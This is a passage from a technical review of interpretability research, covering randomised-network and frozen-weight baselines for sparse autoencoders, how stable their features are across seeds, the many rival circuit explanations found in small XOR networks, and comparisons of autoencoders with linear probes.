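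Researchers report the fraction of the variance in h that the reconstruction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. To interpret a feature, they have a language model read the passages where it is most active and write a description. A language model then uses only this description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. Its success rate is the feature's interpretability score, and people have taken high scores as evidence that an autoencoder found features the model under study uses.

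### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomised-network control to these scores. They used the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers, with the same mean and variance in each matrix as the trained ones;
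- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for a token each time it occurs, so that no word has a consistent input.

For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features at several layers on 100 million tokens of text. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write and test the descriptions.

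For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions did worse than the trained version, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. The results held for several dictionary sizes and looked much the same when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens.

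The features differed between trained and randomised models. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the word *trainers* and another to *papers*. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

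A random network can yield single-word features because it preserves information about which word it received. If an input vector x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. Only the directions change, not the strengths z, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues show with toy models that random networks might also make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

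Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, which the autoencoder may describe faithfully. This is a good objection to the conclusion that autoencoders don't work, but it does not make the score reliable. Adebayo and colleagues applied a fixed method to a random network and got nearly the same map as from the trained one, whereas Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each network and got different features with similar scores, so the problem lies in the measure.

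Two earlier studies had found the opposite. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This fits the larger gap between trained and random models that Heap and colleagues found in their small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained than from random models of chess. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be a special case because useful concepts in text are rare and so already sparse, which may not be true of chess.

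The first version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title names the metrics, and the paper says that autoencoders may capture more in trained models than in random ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did to the autoencoder roughly what Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform weights had done to attention, leaving the language model trained. They tried three baselines:

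- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide when a feature is active stay random, apart from a threshold.

They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. Besides reconstruction, the table shows two tests from standard benchmarks. In sparse probing, a classifier must recognise a concept such as sentiment from the single best feature, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and leave its other facts alone. The figures are averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK design, which picks the strongest features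 across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that good scores on current metrics don't guarantee that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

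"Match" is too strong a word for how the baselines compare with the fully trained version. The abstract reports baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the fully trained version, but the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline did that well on both. Across two language models, two autoencoder designs and all the baselines, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds each, a difference that isn't significant is also weak evidence that two methods are equal.

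The soft-frozen decoder, which gives the most impressive results, isn't very random either. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best match among 73,728 random directions would be around 0.1, so this baseline can still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

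Their results still give good reason to distrust some of the metrics, perhaps more than they say. The editing score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, and the fully trained one scored only 0.527. These similar scores mean that neither autoencoder edited much, which one can see only by running the random baseline.

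Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder found the right features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered directions were mostly the most common ones.

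### The same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the features an autoencoder learns depend on the random seed. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the starting values.

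Feature number 5 in one autoencoder has no particular relation to feature number 5 in the other, so they first had to pair the features up. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They called a feature shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

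By this definition, only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Bigger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

ReLU autoencoders overlapped more, which helps explain why earlier work was reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to two different seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies that found over 90% of features in common on GPT-2 used ReLU autoencoders and smaller dictionaries.

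Features that recurred across seeds had higher interpretability scores on average, but some that didn't recur also scored well. One of these, with a score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. A single autoencoder therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that one should treat its features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

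This is a harder problem than the seed variation in attention weights, because the language model is fixed, yet two runs of the same method produce different descriptions of the same activations.

### Unstable features in a stable region

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, narrow this result considerably. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs.

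This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the studies differ in the model, the part of it, the size of the dictionary and the matching rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The design of the autoencoder matters as well:

| Design | Average active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
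| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

About 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens. TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results here, so the large gap that Korznikov and colleagues found between them on synthetic data may not carry over to real activations.

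The unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing randomly chosen stable features from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. This is partly expected, because training rewards good reconstruction and should reliably find the features that contribute most to it. The word "substring" also appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones.

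Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features don't recur individually, but together they occupy a lower-dimensional region of activation space that is nearly the same in every run. Two runs can span the same plane with different pairs of directions, so that no feature in one matches a feature in the other. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane, but a given feature in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. They caution that this shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises that way.

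They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random parameters. The share of stable features fell sharply, but the interpretability scores could still be high. Checking several seeds therefore reveals a failure that can't be seen in the descriptions. A stable feature could still be a property of the activations that GPT-2 never uses, which is why the test of removing features matters.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

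Jain and Wallace found rival explanations for an attention heatmap by search, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found them with an adversary. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival mechanistic explanations in networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. A mechanistic explanation has to identify which logic gates the network uses and which neurons compute them. They tested two ways of finding such an explanation.

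In the circuit-first search, they listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, ran each one by itself, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they then listed the ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs might have a value of 0, 1 or 2. It computes AND if only 2 counts as "on", and OR if 1 and 2 both do. The search keeps both readings unless one makes a later neuron impossible to label. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

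They started with the algorithm, writing down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and then searching for neurons that behave like the intermediate steps. To pass, the neurons had to respond correctly to every interchange intervention, the kind of replacement that Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also uses. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect placements in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

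Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which they had kept very narrow. They found 3,209 circuits in those layers that each gave the same results as the layers as a whole.

These counts overstate the number of distinct explanations. The 85 circuits presumably include some that differ by one harmless connection. The neuron that adds its inputs only counts them, and AND and OR are both crude descriptions of that. If descriptions could use three values, one would be enough. Méloux and colleagues could reply that researchers do simplify in this way and that their rules don't determine which simplification to prefer.

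The test for circuits was also lenient. It checked only whether a circuit can perform the task alone, which corresponds to Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion. Their completeness criterion might reject many of the 85 circuits, since it is meant to expose a second working circuit. The 159 placements are more worrying because they passed interchange interventions, a much stricter test.

### Whether uniqueness is a fair demand

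Méloux and colleagues accept that there may be more than one explanation. They describe a pragmatic position, in which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. They cite Wu and colleagues' defence of their patching method as an example, and consider the "illusion" debate resolved once the explanation's purpose is stated. That seems optimistic, because Makelov and colleagues were asking which parts of the model carry the information, and a method can control the output without identifying those parts.

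Méloux and colleagues consider several remedies for people who want a single explanation. In their experiments, choosing the simplest candidate still left more than one, and they doubt that an algorithm should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different algorithm. They are more hopeful about stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for the whole state of the network and to justify each part it leaves out. Another option is to require an explanation to pass many different tests. They also acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations treat different quantities as basic but give the same predictions.

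Physicists can translate between the two formulations of mechanics, so having both does no harm. Having two sets of autoencoder features that span the same plane is also harmless, as long as nobody claims that one set is the model's own. Having two circuits made of different neurons can do harm, because disabling one will not remove a behaviour if the model can also use the other. Exclusivity, in Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, is a reasonable requirement here.

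It is unknown how far the result extends to language models. Nobody can list all the circuits in a transformer with billions of parameters, and Méloux and colleagues say their networks differ drastically from such models. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In their experiments, larger networks had more explanations, but networks that performed more tasks had fewer.

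### Autoencoders against simple probes

Another test of autoencoders is whether they help with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that theirs had not helped them detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. For the unseen kinds they used new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They had expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to rely less on accidental patterns in its training data than one built from all the activations.

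The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a trained weight and adds up the results. It performed nearly perfectly, and the autoencoders did worse. Smith and colleagues add that linear probes take little compute, so the autoencoders did not make up for their worse performance by saving compute.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison. They trained probes on autoencoder features in four difficult conditions: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. On average across their datasets, these probes did worse in every condition than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

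Autoencoders did better than standard methods on some datasets, which an average can hide. So Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding autoencoders to a collection of standard methods would improve it. They could not find a combination that consistently beat the standard methods alone. This is a fairer test than comparing two single methods, since a researcher can always choose the best tool for each dataset.

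One reply is that probes need labelled examples, while an autoencoder might reveal something that nobody had thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues tested uses of this kind, such as spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods then achieved similar results. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern in which they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and the advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard on the baseline. Their results were "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post of theirs.

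They say they cannot rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks, and the experiments don't settle whether the features are faithful. A probe is trained directly on the labels, so it can predict them better than even a perfectly accurate account of the model's features. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against inferring faithfulness from task performance also applies when performance is poor. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests faithfulness more directly because it intervenes on the model, and there too autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vectors.

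### Which controls are now routine

Trivial baselines have become common in papers that evaluate methods. Mueller and colleagues include random scores in their benchmark, and Gerasimov and colleagues reuse Heap and colleagues' randomised network. It is less clear that people who propose new methods run these checks. Korznikov and colleagues evidently saw a need for a reminder in 2026, because they include a short checklist. They recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new autoencoder, scoring them on the same metrics, using several seeds where feasible, and judging each metric separately.

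Compute limits how many seeds researchers can run. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours on one GPU, so they used three seeds at a single sparsity level, and one seed for most of their curves and for the interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues ran five seeds on their smallest model. Gerasimov and colleagues did 96 runs, a number that is feasible for GPT-2 but much less so for a large model. Their pooling experiment suggests a way to use seeds that takes less compute. They collected the features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained briefly from there. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

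The search for rival explanations is the least developed control. Méloux and colleagues could do it exhaustively only because their networks had a handful of neurons. Wang and colleagues did not do such a search when they tested their circuit in GPT-2 small.
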